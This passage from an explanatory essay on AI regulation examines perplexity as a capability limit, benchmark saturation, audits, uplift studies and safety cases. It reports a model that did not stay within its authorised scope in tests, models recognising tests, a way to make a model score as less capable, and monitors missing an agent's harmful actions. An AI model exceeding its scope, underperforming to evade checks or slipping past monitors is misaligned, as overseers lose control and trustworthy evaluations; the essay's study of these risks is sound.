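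| A model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki sees the matter as urgent because AI may soon help to lower the score. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will keep up.

Perplexity has an advantage over the EU's threshold, which counts the computation used in training. If a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same computation, the improvement will show in the perplexity score but not in the computation count. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, making this argument in a personal capacity. The researcher's colleague Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to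 base limits on.

### Models that divide text differently

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the score. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, and the natural logarithm of that probability is −80. If the first model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second divides it into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. A rule against going below 0.9 would stop the first developer but not the second, although their models predict the passage equally well.

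O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, treats this as a serious practical flaw, but testers can correct it by dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model, and reporting bits per byte. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes another correction, converting each model's score to a common number of tokens.

Microsoft has already shown that two companies can compare scores. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies use the same tokens, and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the text. Suleyman said that wider comparisons might need bits per byte and different test texts.

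### Whose text, and who can see it

Changing the unit does not correct for differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable one trained mostly on novels. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI keeps such code out of its training data.

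This text is a good test for OpenAI's engineers but a poor one for a regulator, because outsiders cannot inspect it and OpenAI's own models may be more familiar with the company's style. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that recent models look better on OpenAI's graph because developers now train more on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this problem in open-weight models. He measured perplexity on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and the three sets of scores were strongly correlated. A government could also measure perplexity on newly written text, and replace the text for each round of testing.

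Fresh text prevents memorisation, but a developer facing a perplexity limit would want its model to look less capable. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. More subtly, a developer could train a model to give 10% of its probability to a meaningless token at every step. Every real token would then have nine tenths of its former probability, which would raise log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 would score about 0.81, and the developer could recover its full ability by discarding the meaningless token in use. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice this, but could not detect it from the score alone.

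### Progress that perplexity misses

The proposed score measures the base model, before post-training. Pachocki lists this as one of its weaknesses, because writing out intermediate steps makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

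Ivanov estimated the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so 52% of that progress (95% range 35% to 75%) would have continued if perplexity had stayed fixed.

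Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, similarly found that since September 2024 the leading score has risen by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Both figures come from a period without a cap. If a cap blocked progress in pretraining, companies would probably spend more on post-training, so the slowdown could be smaller than a half. Halving the pace could still be very useful to people building monitoring tools.

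### Whether a lower score means more danger

Language models that predict text better also tend to perform better. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted models' average benchmark scores against how well they compressed text, which is equivalent to predicting it, and fitted a straight line to the results. But Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) cautions that perplexity agrees with performance on practical tasks only in some settings.

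Setting a limit is harder than ranking models because the limit has to take effect before a dangerous ability appears. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would emerge at which score. He expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. All of OpenAI's models also improved in other ways as their perplexity fell, so the series cannot show that lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics. Researchers could run a better check by giving Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and Sol's base model similar post-training, then testing whether the two models, which have similar scores, are equally good at breaking into computer systems.

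Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so there is also a lowest achievable score, and its value is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable error if that floor is 0.60, and 55% if it is 0.65. Equal steps in perplexity may therefore represent larger gains in ability as scores fall, and a regulator that spaced its limits evenly could be allowing a larger gain at each step.

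O'Shei would base limits on training or release on what a model does in isolated test environments, including whether it stays within its permitted access. This would measure dangerous behaviour more directly, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. Perplexity is better suited to deciding when to stop and look for new abilities than to deciding whether a model is safe. OpenAI similarly proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

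### Limits that go out of date

A limit based on an ordinary benchmark can become useless within months. The hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, are in Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch had meanwhile replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the change explains little of the rise. On the corrected set, a small model from August 2025 scores 12%, and the best score is now 100%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*.

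If a law drafted in July 2025 had imposed special duties on any model that solved half of the Tier 4 problems, it would have covered no model when legislators began debating it. By autumn 2026, it would have treated a model that had just reached 50% the same as one that solved all of them.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why this keeps happening. An item distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to their ability. By the log-odds formula for ability and difficulty, models with abilities of 4 and 5 answer an item of difficulty 0 correctly 98% and 99% of the time, but an item of difficulty 4.5 only 38% and 62% of the time. As models improve, only the hardest items remain useful, and few people can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such items rises faster and faster with difficulty, and support this with pay data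 from micro1, which supplies expert labour.

They also argue that private test makers will spend too little on replacement tests, because much of the benefit goes to other people. This is a good reason for public funding. A law could also give each threshold an expiry date and name the body that must renew it. OpenAI wants limits that can change as safety techniques improve. Flexible limits last longer, but they give officials more discretion and developers less certainty about the requirements.

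### A release that OpenAI called off

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised. A company can therefore hold back a release because of test results, even with a great deal of money at stake.

A perplexity limit could not have revealed this fault, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not what it is inclined to do. A mathematics benchmark would have missed it too. OpenAI had to run tests in which the model could exceed its instructions, and then someone had to decide how much unreliability to accept.

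OpenAI also made the decision without knowing what its competitors would do. It says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September "at a real competitive cost", and that it often cannot tell whether other developers apply comparable standards. This is a strong argument for common rules, though OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down when it does.

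### Evidence from outside the test

An outside audit can check whether the tested model was the one the developer plans to release, whether the developer left out bad results, and who can use the model inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. Auditors depend more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues describe the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for developers of advanced models. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider the top two not yet feasible.

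An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when its assumptions no longer hold. Because companies usually pay their auditors, they also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a public-interest body to supervise auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal, but these safeguards would constrain those organisations too.

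Evaluators placed inside a company could watch decisions as they happen. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to ensure the results are useful. An evaluator with access to every training record may still be unable to publish an alarming one. Before the arrangement starts, the contract should specify which records the evaluator can see, who receives a warning, and what the company may remove from the public report.

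NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) covers uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. "SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST published the draft on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

Uplift studies need many participants. Suppose 20 of 100 people with the model complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one, compared with 10 of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9.8 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points. With 400 people in each group, the margin would halve. But recruiting that many people takes time, and the developer may have a better model by the time the study ends. An uplift study is therefore more useful for checking whether a quick benchmark predicts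 how much a model actually helps people than for clearing every new release.

Incident reports can reveal dangers that testers had not imagined, as AISI's accident in July did. Comparing products by their incident reports requires knowing how much each product was used. Twelve reports from a million tasks is a lower rate than three from 100,000, though the larger count may sound worse. Penalising companies for the number of reports would encourage them to report less. A regulator could instead penalise concealment, and reopen its release decision after a serious incident.

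A safety case is a written argument that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. It brings together the different kinds of evidence to support each step. Pachocki wants developers to agree on standards for adversarial testing of these arguments before a model's first use.

For example, a developer might argue in a safety case that its agent attempts a harmful action in one task in 10,000 and that a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions, so one gets through in every 200,000 tasks. A critic could object that the developer measured the 5% on obvious cases. If the monitor misses half of the agent's real attempts, one gets through in every 20,000 tasks. Others can challenge the developer's assumption because it is written in the safety case, whereas it would be hidden in a single overall score.

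### Standard tests or expert judgement

The main argument for public, standard tests is fairness. Developers can find out what the rule requires, the same result has the same consequence for a small company and a large one, and a court can check whether officials followed the rule. Expert reviewers, by contrast, may disagree with each other or favour companies they hope to work for. After the unexplained restrictions of June 2026, American developers have good reason to want more predictable rules.

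*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that no benchmark can measure ability in general, because any test is finite and reflects a particular context. It compares general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper accepts that benchmarks are useful for narrower purposes. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports a similar view from Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks and considers them broken but not beyond repair.

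Esposito and Zhang propose publishing the testing procedure and keeping the current questions secret, but this does not settle what to do when a model passes but an expert finds something alarming. OpenAI concedes that even shared standards will require some judgement.

A regulator could require a model to pass both a standard test and an expert review. If each wrongly clears 20% of unsafe models and their errors are independent, together they clear only 4%. But if each wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, together they reject 19%. The errors will also be correlated if the experts base their opinion on the test score, so the experts should examine other evidence and record their view before they see the score.

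A better rule would block a release after a bad test result until the developer had explained or fixed the fault. A good result would only allow expert review to proceed. The experts could still stop a model for a reason that no test covered, but they would have to publish that reason, at least in summary, and let the developer appeal. The review would also need a deadline, or a regulator with too few experts could block a model by never finishing the review.
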